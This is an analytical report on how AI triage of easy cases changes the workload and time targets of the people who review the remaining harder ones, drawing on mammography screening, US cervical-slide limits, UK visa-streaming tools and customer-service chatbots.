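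Missing reading times also suggest that 25% is too low. Only the AI viewer recorded times, and some radiologists used it just for the tagged examinations, which a special tab presented one after another. They then switched to their usual software for the rest, because it could enlarge all four images at once, which the AI viewer at first could not, and because using the same software as their colleagues made the consensus conference easier. These radiologists had created something like a hard-case queue for themselves, but its reading times were not recorded. If they tended to read the harder examinations in their usual software, the true average for untagged examinations is above 67 seconds. At 80 seconds, the shortfall would be 30%.

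Interruptions could also make the shortfall look smaller than it is. In Norway, readings of more than ten minutes made up only 0.6% of the total, but excluding them lowered the average from 48 to 41 seconds. If phone calls and other interruptions added ten seconds to the average German reading of either kind, the actual reading times would be 29 and 57 seconds, and the shortfall would be 29%.

Radiologists in PRAIM worked through lists that included the examinations the software had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if radiologists had left those examinations unread, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15% lower. The radiologists would have missed 20 of the AI group's 1,679 cancers, which were found in the tagged examinations. But the calculation assumes that radiologists would make the same decisions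 about the other examinations if those tagged as normal were removed from the list.

Reading times might change too. Radiologists who know that the software could not confidently classify any examination on their list might look longer at each one. If they took 10% longer, the old target would leave them with 32% too little time. Or they might get used to the new list and speed up.

The untagged examinations are also easier as a group than a queue of only difficult cases would be. More than three-quarters of them never reached a consensus conference, and half of those without an alert took 30 seconds or less to read. Many were probably ordinary examinations that scored just above the threshold for a tag.

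Before removing any examinations, a screening centre could check several of these points by running the software for a month with the tags hidden, recording how long radiologists spend on each kind of examination, and putting its own times into the formula. Only a trial could show how radiologists behave once the easy examinations are gone.

### Fewer examinations or fewer minutes?

Eisemann and colleagues say that leaving the tagged examinations unread would reduce workload by 56.7%, the share of examinations the software tagged across both groups. Based on reading times in the AI group, it would reduce reading time by 43%. Most reports on AI in breast screening also measure workload by counting examinations or readings, so they probably overstate the time saved whenever the software removes the quicker ones.

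The Swedish MASAI trial provides the largest randomised evidence. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its full results for about 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. In the AI group, software sent each examination to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in this group and 73.8% in the group with standard double reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups.

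Radiologists in the AI group made 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group, according to FMAI Hub's *MASAI Trial*. The researchers stated in their interim results that they had not measured the time saved. Springer Medicine quotes their estimate that one radiologist would have needed 4.6 fewer months for the readings up to that point, assuming 50 examinations an hour. The estimate applies the same average speed to every skipped reading, although most of these were second readings of low-risk examinations.

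Denmark's Capital Region uses a similar system. In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared 60,751 women screened before the region introduced AI with 58,246 screened afterwards. Workload, measured by the number of readings, fell by 33.5% because two-thirds of examinations needed one reading instead of two. At the German reading times, this would save about 27% of reading time.

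Vejborg (2026), who heads the Danish screening programme, estimates in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* that recalling a woman for a diagnostic work-up takes as much work as 30 to 50 single readings. The programme's recall rate fell from 3.09% to 2.46% after it introduced AI. That is about six fewer work-ups per 1,000 women, which saves as much work as another 190 to 315 readings, on top of the 669 that radiologists skipped. However, the recall rate had been 2.5% in the previous screening round, so the fall may have been a return to normal rather than an effect of AI.

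Neither the Danish nor the Swedish programme tests a queue of only difficult cases, because one radiologist still reads every low-risk examination. In Denmark, low-risk examinations fell from 67% of all readings to about 50%. In Sweden, the fall in readings implies that about nine in ten examinations had a single reader, so easy examinations probably still made up most of the list. The good results from both countries therefore don't rule out that radiologists would do worse on a list with no easy examinations.

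Sarah Verboom and colleagues calculated that under full confidence-based routing, with two radiologists reading every case the AI was unsure about, radiologists would read 61.9% of cases. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports this as a 38.1% reduction in workload. According to AJMC, Verboom's team said further research, ideally a prospective trial, was needed to show how much reading time this would save.

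In an older simulation by Raya-Povedano and colleagues, sorting by AI reduced the number of readings by 72%, from 31,974 to 8,830, but reading time by only 30%, from 222 hours to 156, according to AuntMinnie. The loss of easy examinations doesn't explain the whole gap, because the simulation also replaced ordinary mammograms with tomosynthesis, which takes longer to read.

Hovda and colleagues estimated that reading screening mammograms for the whole Norwegian programme takes 6.5 person-years of work a year, only 9% of breast radiologists' total workload. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save half of that, about 3.3 person-years. But if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5% as a result, the additional work-ups would take 4.6 person-years, more than the time saved.

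Under the Norwegian proposal, AI would replace one reader for every examination, and the other reader would still see the same mix of easy and hard ones. The average reading time should stay about the same, so the old hourly target would still fit.

### Lists without normal examinations

There is little direct evidence on how radiologists experience lists with no normal examinations, but Parikh and Lexa (2026) offer an informed opinion in their review, *Radiologist burnout*. They suggest that reading only highly complex studies all day may cause stress. They also argue that a large number of normal studies helps radiologists recalibrate and remember what normal anatomy looks like.

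The surveys that Parikh and Lexa review are about AI use in general. A survey of 6,726 radiologists in China found burnout in 40.9% of those who used AI and 38.6% of those who didn't. Another Chinese survey found less burnout among radiologists who had used AI for longer. Neither result shows whether AI causes or prevents burnout, since departments with heavy workloads may adopt it sooner and exhausted radiologists may leave.

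Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, raise similar concerns about British plans for chest X-rays. They warn that removing the normal ones could leave radiologists with more complex work, more fatigue and a greater risk of error. Radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray might also become less confident about calling one normal. They could then send more healthy patients for further tests, which would use up some of the time the software had saved.

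Radiologists could use the time AI saves for the difficult cases. In RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, Lauritzen describes AI as freeing radiologists to concentrate on high-risk screenings and patients who need follow-up. This will happen only if employers don't fill the saved hours with more examinations at the same pace as before.

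Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks, mixed lists, or randomly giving radiologists some of the normal X-rays. The German times give a rough estimate of how the last idea would affect reading time in mammography. Adding one examination tagged as normal for every five untagged ones would reduce the saving in reading time from 46% to 40%, and the right target would be about 58 examinations an hour. The random sample would also let a screening centre check whether the tagged examinations were in fact normal.

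## Daily limits for people who read cervical smears

US laboratories that check cervical smears already weight cases by the work they take, much as the points system for German mammograms would. A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells on a glass slide. A cytologist searches the slide under a microscope for cells that could become cancerous and passes anything suspicious to a pathologist, the doctor who makes the diagnosis. Federal rules limit how many slides a cytologist may read in a day, and regulators had to rework the limit when machines began doing part of the search.

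### A hundred slides a day

Regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) limit a cytologist to 100 slides in 24 hours, counting work at every laboratory (42 CFR 493.1274). A cytologist who examines all 100 must spread them over at least eight hours, which allows an average of 4.8 minutes a slide with no breaks. Someone who reads for only four hours may examine at most 50.

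A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each cytologist, based on that person's performance, and reassess it at least every six months. Under the rule, which Roberson (2012) quotes, laboratories may not use the 100-slide maximum as a performance target. In *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Gutierrez (2016) traces the figure of 100 to expert consensus.

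### Machines that choose where to look

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and picks out 22 small areas, called fields of view. If the cytologist sees nothing abnormal in them, the slide is negative. Otherwise the cytologist examines the whole slide (a full manual review). A rival machine, FocalPoint, followed in 2008 and shows ten fields. Its maker, BD, also lets laboratories skip human review of the lowest-risk slides, up to 25% of the total.

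The FDA allowed up to 200 slides a day with ThinPrep and 170 with FocalPoint because reading a few fields is quicker than searching a whole slide, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. The evidence for the 200-slide limit was thin because the researchers in the ThinPrep trial estimated daily averages by scaling up hourly rates to an eight-hour day. These estimates ranged from 109 to 230 slides for the eight cytologists. The one with the average of 230 read slides for only about four and a half hours a day, completing roughly 129.

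The new limits also confused laboratories. Suppose a cytologist reads only the fields on 120 slides, and the fields and then the whole slide on another 40. The total of 160 is well below 200, but those 40 slides took far more work than the rest. In 2010 the FDA reported that laboratories were counting in different ways because the machines' labels were hard to interpret. It also reported that supervisors were not setting the personal limits the law required.

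### Counting slides by the work they need

The FDA responded by giving each slide a weight and applying the old maximum of 100 to the weighted total. Gutierrez converts the weights into minutes by dividing an eight-hour day by 100.

| What the cytologist examines | Counts as | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected fields only | 0.5 slides | 2.4 minutes |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
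| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

The cytologist in the example has done 120 × 0.5 + 40 × 1.5 = 120 slides' worth of work, which is over the limit. If every slide goes through the machine and a share r of them needs a full review, the average weight is 0.5 + r, so

maximum slides per day = 100 / (0.5 + r)

When 20% of slides need a full review, the maximum is 143 slides. If a laboratory used FocalPoint to remove the 25% of slides with the lowest risk, and none of those needed a full review, the share needing one would rise to 27% and the maximum would fall to 130. A fixed limit of 143 slides would have let the workload rise by 10%. The weighted limit adjusts to the harder mix, as the German points would, provided the weights are right. They may be wrong, because the remaining slides could take longer than the obviously normal ones the machine removed, even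 when the cytologist reads only the fields.

The weights reflect the review the cytologist did, even if the slide needed a fuller one. A doubtful slide counts as 1.5 if the cytologist examines all of it, but only 0.5 if they decide that the fields look normal. A laboratory can therefore have more slides read within the limit if its cytologists do fewer full reviews. At a full-review rate of 3%, which one Irish laboratory reported, the maximum rises to 189 slides.

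### Faster reading, fewer findings

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging*, tested what happens when the same people read faster. Three cytologists at an Indianapolis laboratory read 9,667 slides over eight weeks. They worked at their usual speed for three weeks and as fast as they felt was safe for the next three. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked them to aim for about 15% more slides than in the middle period, but told them this was not a quota. Other cytologists rescreened every slide.

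| | Usual speed | Fastest period |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 88 | 118 |
| Weighted slides per day | 66 | 83 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Abnormal slides found | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Misses found by rescreening | 11 | 21 |

The weighted figures come from applying the FDA's formula to the study's averages, and both are within the legal limit. The published results for the fastest period are slightly inconsistent, since the cytologists' individual totals give 8.6% abnormal instead of 8.3%. Even with the higher figure, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02 in a rough test that treats every slide as independent).

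Some of the fall may be due to differences between the slides used in each period. At the original rate, the cytologists would have found about 57 more abnormal slides in the fastest period than they did. Rescreening found only about nine more misses than expected. But Elsheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that rescreening catches 30% of misses, so the true number of extra misses might be around 30, or about half the shortfall.

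Other evidence from the study suggests that the cytologists did start to overlook faint signs. Among the borderline findings they reported, the share with a high-risk type of HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancers, rose from 48% to 59%, apparently because they were reporting only the more convincing cases. In later interviews, they said they had ignored subtle clues that would normally have led them to examine the whole slide. The British mammogram readers also became stricter as a session went on and missed few extra cancers, but they chose their own pace.

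Three cytologists are too few to show how much detection falls at a given speed, and they may have taken less care because they knew colleagues would recheck everything. Elsheikh (2015) reports similar results from a similar experiment with three cytologists using FocalPoint. Elsheikh worked on both experiments, so they are not fully independent.

Elsheikh also describes a review that compared laboratories' results with ThinPrep at different workloads, counting every slide as one. The machine helped cytologists find more high-grade lesions, the abnormalities most likely to become cancer, at workloads of 60 to 103 slides a day but not above 103. This comparison covers more people, but the laboratories could have differed in many ways besides speed.

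### The argument over a lower limit

In 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that a laboratory's cytologists average no more than 70 weighted slides a day, in at most seven hours of reading. If 20% of slides get a full review, this comes to 100 slides at 4.2 minutes each. At the same rate of full review, the legal limit allows 143 slides in eight hours, or 3.4 minutes each, which is faster than the reading pace at which detection fell in Indianapolis.

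The society also recommended full reviews of at least 15% of slides, or twice the share that turn out to be abnormal, whichever is higher. This minimum prevents a laboratory from making room for more slides under the weighted limit by cutting full reviews to 3%. It could still lead to pointless reviews if cytologists examined easy slides just to reach 15%.

Laboratories have a serious argument for higher volumes, because fewer people are available to do the work. *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025) cites a 38% fall between 2005 and 2022 in the number of cytologists taking a national proficiency test in reading smears. A laboratory that handles 1,000 slides a day and fully reviews 20% of them needs seven cytologists at the legal maximum but ten at the society's recommended average. If it can't hire the other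 three, patients wait longer for their results.

However, few laboratories seem to have been working near the maximum. Birdsong (2012) cites a New York survey in which 59 of 67 laboratories reported rates no higher than 50 to 69 slides a day, and only three reported more than 90. New York is not typical, because it has its own limit of 80 cervical slides a day. But an average of 70 would probably have changed little for most of those laboratories.

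In August 2026 the New York State Department of Health proposed raising that limit to 100 slides for eight hours of actual reading (*Specialty Requirements by Category*, 2026). Someone who reads for seven hours could then examine 87 slides instead of 70. The proposal would also delete an exception that lets laboratory directors approve up to 96 slides for cytologists with a good record, so the higher number would no longer depend on special approval. Directors would still have to set personal limits.

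### AI galleries

In January 2024 the FDA authorised the Genius Digital Diagnostics System, made by Hologic, which also makes ThinPrep. Its AI searches a scan of the whole slide and shows the cytologist 30 images of cells, with up to 30 more on request. A cytologist who is still unsure examines the glass slide. Innolitics, which republishes FDA records, lists no other device in this category.

The FDA kept the old weights in its *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*. A gallery counts as half a slide, or as 1.5 slides if a full review under the microscope follows. A cytologist may therefore read 200 cases a day if none needs the microscope, which allows 144 seconds per case in an eight-hour day.

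In Murphy and colleagues' study, two cytologists took an average of 133 seconds a case with the older ThinPrep Imaging system and 65 with the newer Genius. A weight of 0.5 roughly fits ThinPrep Imaging but seems too high for Genius. If the FDA based the weight on those 65 seconds, it would be about 0.23, and the limit would rise to 444 cases a day.

That would repeat the mistake of the original ThinPrep trial, because nobody in the study read 444 cases in a day. The time people take in a short test may also differ from the time they need to read accurately. With Genius, the study's readers agreed with the original diagnosis on 92% of negative cases, compared with 96% with the older system. They agreed on 85% of abnormal cases, compared with 76%, but there were only 87 of these and the difference could be due to chance.

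Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) reports that reading time made no difference to accuracy among 12 cytologists, whose median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds a case. But as with the radiologists, this compares different people, so it doesn't show whether the same person's accuracy would change if they read faster. With only 12 people, the study could also easily have missed a moderate relationship.

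*Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on workload after a laboratory adopts Genius. The study covered 512,177 cases at one large US laboratory. Cytologists' average daily caseload rose from 74.5 to 94.7, and results came back sooner. The share of cases reported as abnormal rose from 4.9% to 6.4%, so the cytologists were not simply passing more slides as normal. Without biopsy results, though, the researchers could not tell how many of the extra findings were real. A Hologic employee co-wrote both this study and Murphy's.

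Even after the increase, the cytologists averaged less than half of the 200 cases that the limit allows, so the results provide little evidence about accuracy at the maximum. The change was greater for the pathologists, whose daily reviews rose from 24.5 to 47.3 each. Pathologists mostly see slides that a cytologist has found suspicious, so their work is much closer to a hard-case queue than that of cytologists, who see more than 90% negative slides. The limit covers only the first reading of a slide, so it does not protect pathologists when faster screening sends them more cases.

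### When the maximum becomes the target

The Indianapolis cytologists treated a suggested number as a quota even though the researchers had told them not to. Two used timers to keep up their pace. They stopped showing difficult slides to colleagues because it took too long, and sometimes couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They said they had thought less about patients and more about getting through slides, and felt guilty about it.

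A legal maximum can have the same effect. Elsheikh writes that some laboratories encourage cytologists to meet "productivity expectations", which generally fall outside the ban on targets because they vary from person to person and are not compulsory. On its web page for the *Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, Hologic advertises the half-slide weight as a way to increase "workload potential". When supervisors set no personal limits, as the FDA found in 2010, the national maximum is the only limit a laboratory has.

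Personal limits are hard to set well because serious misses are rare and supervisors see few of them. Laboratories routinely recheck 10% of negative slides. One person reads 10,000 slides in roughly six months. At the miss rates in the Indianapolis study, rechecking 10% of those slides would reveal about four misses if the person had read at the usual speed and seven at the fastest, which are too close for a supervisor to tell apart reliably.

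Gutierrez proposed measuring reading times instead. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had timed 102 cytologists. For full reviews, the median time was close to the 4.8 minutes per slide that the limit allows, but at the slower end of the range, 100 slides would take more than eight hours. Under the proposal, each cytologist would start with weights based on the median times, and the machine would update them every few weeks from that person's own speed. This would help slow, careful readers, whose slides would count for more. But a cytologist who hurried would get lower weights, and so a higher limit, and could then hurry even more. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a fixed range, which would restrict how far this could go but not prevent it.

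Weights may be more useful for measuring output than for setting a maximum. A full review takes three times as long as a look at the fields, but it earns no extra credit if a laboratory judges cytologists by the number of slides they finish. If the laboratory counts weighted slides instead, both earn the same credit per minute, so a cytologist loses no credit by examining a doubtful slide properly. Similarly, an employer could credit reviewers in a hard-case queue for the time it takes to phone for a missing record.

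## Visa officers and customer-service agents whose cases are sorted by software

The cytologists' limit weights each slide by how much review it turned out to need. The UK Home Office instead sets its visa officers' pace in advance, with a separate daily target for each category that software assigns to applications. Separate targets prevent much of the time shortage that a single target would cause in a queue of hard cases, but they may also lead officers to expect a particular answer. Customer-service agents' work changes in a similar way when chatbots take the simple requests, although good before-and-after data are hard to find.

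### Green, amber and red

From 2015 the Home Office used a streaming tool that rated visa applications green (low risk), amber (medium) or red (high), though an officer still decided every application. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) examined how this system worked at two decision centres. Bolt was then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who reports to Parliament on the Home Office's immigration work.

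The table shows the Croydon benchmarks for visitor visas and the results for January and February 2017. The minutes are based on a 7.4-hour working day.

| Rating | Decisions expected per day | Minutes for each | Applications | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 6 | 13,560 | 96% |
| Amber | 35 | 13 | 3,662 | 81% |
| Red | 25 | 18 | 6,421 | 49% |

With this mix, an officer working at the benchmarks would decide about 44 applications a day. If software had decided all the green applications and managers had kept a single target of 44, officers would have had 36% less time than they needed, by the formula used for the German mammograms. Separate benchmarks avoid this because the expected number falls to about 28 a day when only amber and red applications remain.

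That helps only if the benchmarks are right and managers keep to them. Managers said they had set the benchmarks with staff, but the inspectors could not say whether they were appropriate. In Istanbul, which had similar benchmarks, officers averaged 137 visitor decisions a day at the peak in late 2016, or just over three minutes each. Even for "super green" applications, which needed little or no judgement, the benchmark was only 100 a day. Managers said they had borrowed some officers and that others may have worked longer days, so the true pace may have been a little slower.

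### What the files showed

Inspectors sampled 409 decisions from the two centres. They could not tell whether 81 of these were reasonable, because officers had not kept enough documents. They disputed 30 decisions, 27 of them refusals, although the sample contained more refusals than grants. The Home Office reversed seven of the 30, accepted that two were of poor quality, stood by 14 and agreed to reassess the rest.

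In one case, a delivery driver in Israel applied to join a trip that his employer was paying for. The employer had confirmed the details to the Home Office, but the officer refused the application for lack of evidence about the job and the employer's finances. The Home Office later reversed the refusal, but by then the group had travelled. After the employer said it would no longer pay for a trip, the Home Office refused the application again.

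Speed does not explain the differences between the centres. From August to October 2016, Istanbul's officers averaged 72 to 117 visitor decisions a day, while Croydon's averaged 34 to 59. Yet inspectors found 44 of 129 refusal letters unsatisfactory at Croydon, compared with 27 of 127 at Istanbul. They also found incomplete or generic notes in 25 of 40 granted visitor applications at Croydon and in none of 40 at Istanbul.

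Istanbul had nearly all the managers it needed, while Croydon had only two to six managers for eight posts. Croydon's officers also had to do their own photocopying, and managers there said the benchmarks allowed no time for it. Inspectors found no documents in 47 Croydon files, compared with 14 in Istanbul. People are likely to skip work that their targets allow no time for.

Bolt did not break the errors down by rating, so these results can't show whether officers did worse on the red applications.

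### What a rating tells the officer

Bolt warned that ratings could cause confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence that supports what they already expect and give too little weight to the rest. The checking rules could have strengthened this bias, because an officer needed a manager's approval to refuse a green application or grant a red one. Granting a green application required neither approval nor copies of documents, so it was clearly the default. The default for red applications is less obvious, because a refusal required a letter and a grant required both approval and copies.

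Officers went against the rating on more than 3,600 visitor applications in the first two months of 2017. With five managers, that is about 18 for each manager to approve every working day. Officers did not treat red as an instruction to refuse. Among applications to settle in the UK, they granted a larger share of the red ones (72%) than of the amber ones (63%).

It is harder to tell whether officers read the green applications properly. Bolt (2020) reports in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* that officers granted 99.5% of green visitor applications from Africa and 55% of red ones. The higher figure could mean that the tool was good at finding strong applications, or that officers barely looked at them. If one green application in 100 deserved refusal, a perfect officer would grant 99%, and one who approved every file unread would grant 100%. Managers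 could hardly tell the two apart by grant rate, so they would need to recheck a sample of granted green applications, which the mandatory checks left out.

The Home Office's guidance warned that setting an expected grant rate for each stream could lead to unconscious bias, but it also told managers that green cases "should normally fall to be issued". Bolt was confident that officers assessed red applications individually but less sure that they did so for green ones.

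At all four centres that inspectors visited in 2019, staff said managers were reluctant to let them postpone a decision for further checks, so they felt forced to decide with the information they had. By then, Croydon's daily expectation had fallen to 22.5 for red visitor applications and 54 for green. All the figures for the four centres are nine-tenths of a whole number, which suggests that planners had reduced them by a tenth to allow for other duties. If so, the underlying figure for red was still 25, and officers had gained time only for the easier streams.

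### The 2020 legal challenge

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights group, challenged the tool in court. They argued that its use of nationality in ratings was unlawful race discrimination, and that the tool contained feedback loops that could lead to further discrimination.

A feedback loop can arise when officers examine some groups of applications more closely than others. Suppose 5% of applications from each of two countries contain a forged document. Officers have 18 minutes for each application from the first country and find 80% of the forgeries, but they have six minutes for each one from the second and find 40%. The records will show forgeries in 4% of applications from the first country and 2% from the second. A tool that uses these records will rate the first country as twice as risky, and officers will keep examining its applications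 more closely.

The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020 in response to the case, according to *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023). Its replacement first used four questions about travel history, the cost of the trip, employment and length of stay. In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities whose applications could receive extra scrutiny, under a new ministerial authorisation.

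### A queue of complex applications

The current system, the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), dates from November 2021. It sends non-complex applications to junior officers and complex ones to more senior officers. The senior officers therefore have something close to a queue of only hard cases, although junior officers, rather than software, still decide the easy ones.

When Neal's inspectors visited, the daily target was 40 to 50 decisions for junior officers and 25 for senior ones. Junior officers said that they either granted an application or passed it to a senior officer, and only the grants counted towards their target.

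Junior officers referred 529, or about one in seven, of the 3,620 applications received on 1 November 2022 that the system had first sorted as non-complex. Referrals did not count towards an officer's target, so at that rate an officer with a target of 45 would have to open about 53 files to meet it. Junior officers might have referred more cases if referrals had counted.

Inspectors found no sign that the routing had influenced the decision in 81 of 100 sampled files. The other 19 included a statement that the officer had taken the routing into account, which staff described as standard wording. The sample is weak evidence that routing had no influence, because officers' notes rarely show how closely they read the file. Officers also said that they ignored the routing result, but a senior officer who receives only complex applications knows the result without looking. A better test would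 give senior officers some non-complex applications without telling them and compare their decisions with those of junior officers.

### Targets in 2025

*An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026) describes the arrangements in 2025. CARS sorted visitor applications and some student applications, but not work visa applications, which were split separately into complex and non-complex cases. The table shows the number of decisions expected each day.

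| Visa | Complex | Non-complex |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor | 22–35 | 35–80 |
| Student | 25 | 45–60 |
| Short-term student | 18 | None |
| Temporary worker | 20 | 50 |
| Seasonal worker | 20 | 70 |

The visitor benchmarks varied because officers rotated between three groups of countries, spending five or six weeks on each. Some officers could meet the benchmark for one group but struggled with the others.

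CARS classed 21% of visitor applications as complex between January 2024 and June 2025, compared with 42% on the one day in 2022 that Neal examined. That day may not have been typical, but managers had told Neal's inspectors that they intended to be "bolder with the tool", which was likely to increase the share classed as non-complex.

Moving the easiest complex applications into the non-complex queue makes both queues harder on average. Suppose 58 non-complex applications take eight minutes each and 42 complex ones average 18 minutes. If the software moves 21 complex applications that take 13 minutes each, the average rises from eight minutes to 9.3 in the non-complex queue and from 18 to 23 in the complex one. The total work is unchanged, but both daily targets need to fall. The 2025 visitor benchmarks range both lower and higher than the 2022 targets, so they do not show whether managers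 made this adjustment.

Some student applications took up to 90 minutes. An officer with 25 applications to decide in a day has about 18 minutes for each, and a single 90-minute file leaves less than 15 minutes for each of the other 24. The benchmarks did not change during busy periods, and some officers said it was impossible to read every document and still meet them. One senior manager accepted that the student team might have "a reputation for quantity over quality".

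Applications that officers postponed for checks still did not count toward the target. Some work visa officers told inspectors that they skipped checks and interviews they should have requested, because granting the visa was quicker and easier. Officers requested no additional checks or interviews for 43% of the student applications that CARS had classed as complex. Many of these may not have needed any, but a target that gives no credit for checks discourages officers from finding out.

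Extra time would not resolve every doubtful case. Between January 2024 and June 2025, the Home Office got no reply to 36,263 requests to verify documents for visitor visas. It usually waited three days, sent a reminder, waited another three days and then decided on the available evidence.

Feedback could push officers towards refusal. They could hear that someone they admitted later claimed asylum, but they would rarely learn that someone they refused would have gone home on time. An officer under pressure might therefore grant the applications that look easy and refuse the doubtful ones.

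Managers would struggle to detect either tendency from their routine checks. For experienced visitor visa officers, they checked at least 25% of non-complex decisions and 50% of complex ones, but only on one day a month, which is roughly 1% and 2% of the month's decisions of each kind. The policy Neal described had called for checking 10% of both kinds every day, although inspectors found that managers did not always have time to do this.

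### Customer service after chatbots

There is little good evidence on how customer-service work changes once chatbots answer the simple requests. Average handling time should rise even if agents work as before, because the remaining calls are harder. A useful study would therefore have to compare calls of the same kind before and after the chatbot is introduced, and track errors, repeat calls, strain and staff turnover. It is also unclear how many employers have changed their handling-time targets.

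Bolt reports that the Home Office's contact centre for visa applicants received 202,882 enquiries between April and September 2018. About 30% of the people who contacted it wanted an update on an application, and two-thirds of those applications were still within the published waiting time. Another 15% asked about processing times. A chatbot could plausibly answer this 15% and the people whose applications were still within the waiting time, who together accounted for about 35% of enquiries.

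Suppose, using invented times, that the enquiries the chatbot takes over take agents four minutes each and the others take eight. The agents' average is 6.6 minutes per enquiry before the chatbot is introduced and eight afterwards. If the employer keeps the old target of 6.6 minutes, agents have 17.5% less time than they need.

AI that drafts answers or finds the right rule might also shorten the difficult calls, but it would have to shorten them by 17.5% for agents to meet the old target. If it shortened them by 10%, agents would still fall about 8% short of the target. Software can also create work. Officers at the visa centres told Neal's inspectors that they were correcting more and more routing errors, which were often caused by staff entering information wrongly.

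An employer may gain nothing by making agents hurry. If 10% of customers call back after an eight-minute call, each solved problem takes 8.9 minutes on average, assuming that repeat calls are just as long and fail just as often. If agents cut calls to 6.6 minutes and 26% of customers call back, each solved problem still takes 8.9 minutes, so agents take more calls per hour without solving more problems.

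Customer-service agents have less control over their time than visa officers. An officer can put a difficult file aside or make up time on the next one, but an agent has a customer on the line and perhaps others waiting. Some of those customers may already be annoyed because the chatbot could not help them.

### Is harder work better work?

Harder work could also be more satisfying. Few people enjoy telling callers all day that their applications are still within the normal waiting time. Agents might be less bored and more likely to stay if the difficult calls are more varied and they have time to resolve them. But the easy calls may have given them a rest.

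The visa inspections contain relevant comments but no measurements. In 2019, officers complained that reliance on the streaming tool had "dumbed down" their role. Neal's inspectors found a positive culture at both UK centres they visited, and one employee said they had never been happier as a civil servant. Tuckett quotes an officer who described working on one group of countries as "fighting for my life". These comments are compatible with the idea that people like demanding work when they have enough time and support, but the inspectors did not test this idea.

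### Separate targets without labels

An employer could allow more time for hard cases without telling reviewers which ones the software considers hard. Under Croydon's 2017 benchmarks of 75 green or 25 red applications a day, 30 green and 15 red applications make up one day's work. A manager could give an officer all 45 in random order, without their ratings, and let the officer decide how long to spend on each. This would also work for written customer enquiries, but not for live calls, which agents cannot plan in advance.

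One objection, which a manager raised with Neal's inspectors, is that officers who are unaware of risks might not make the right decision. This is a good reason to tell an officer that a particular employer's name often appears on forged bank statements, because the officer can check for it. A general label is less useful. One CARS profile classed an application as complex if the applicant had a certain nationality and applied for a six-month visa at a certain centre. About 6% of the people who matched it had claimed asylum after getting a visa, but the profile gave officers nothing specific to check.

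Lists that mix simple and complex applications would cost more, because every officer would need the skills to decide the complex ones. For visitor visas, the Home Office gives senior officers 12 days of initial training and junior officers five.
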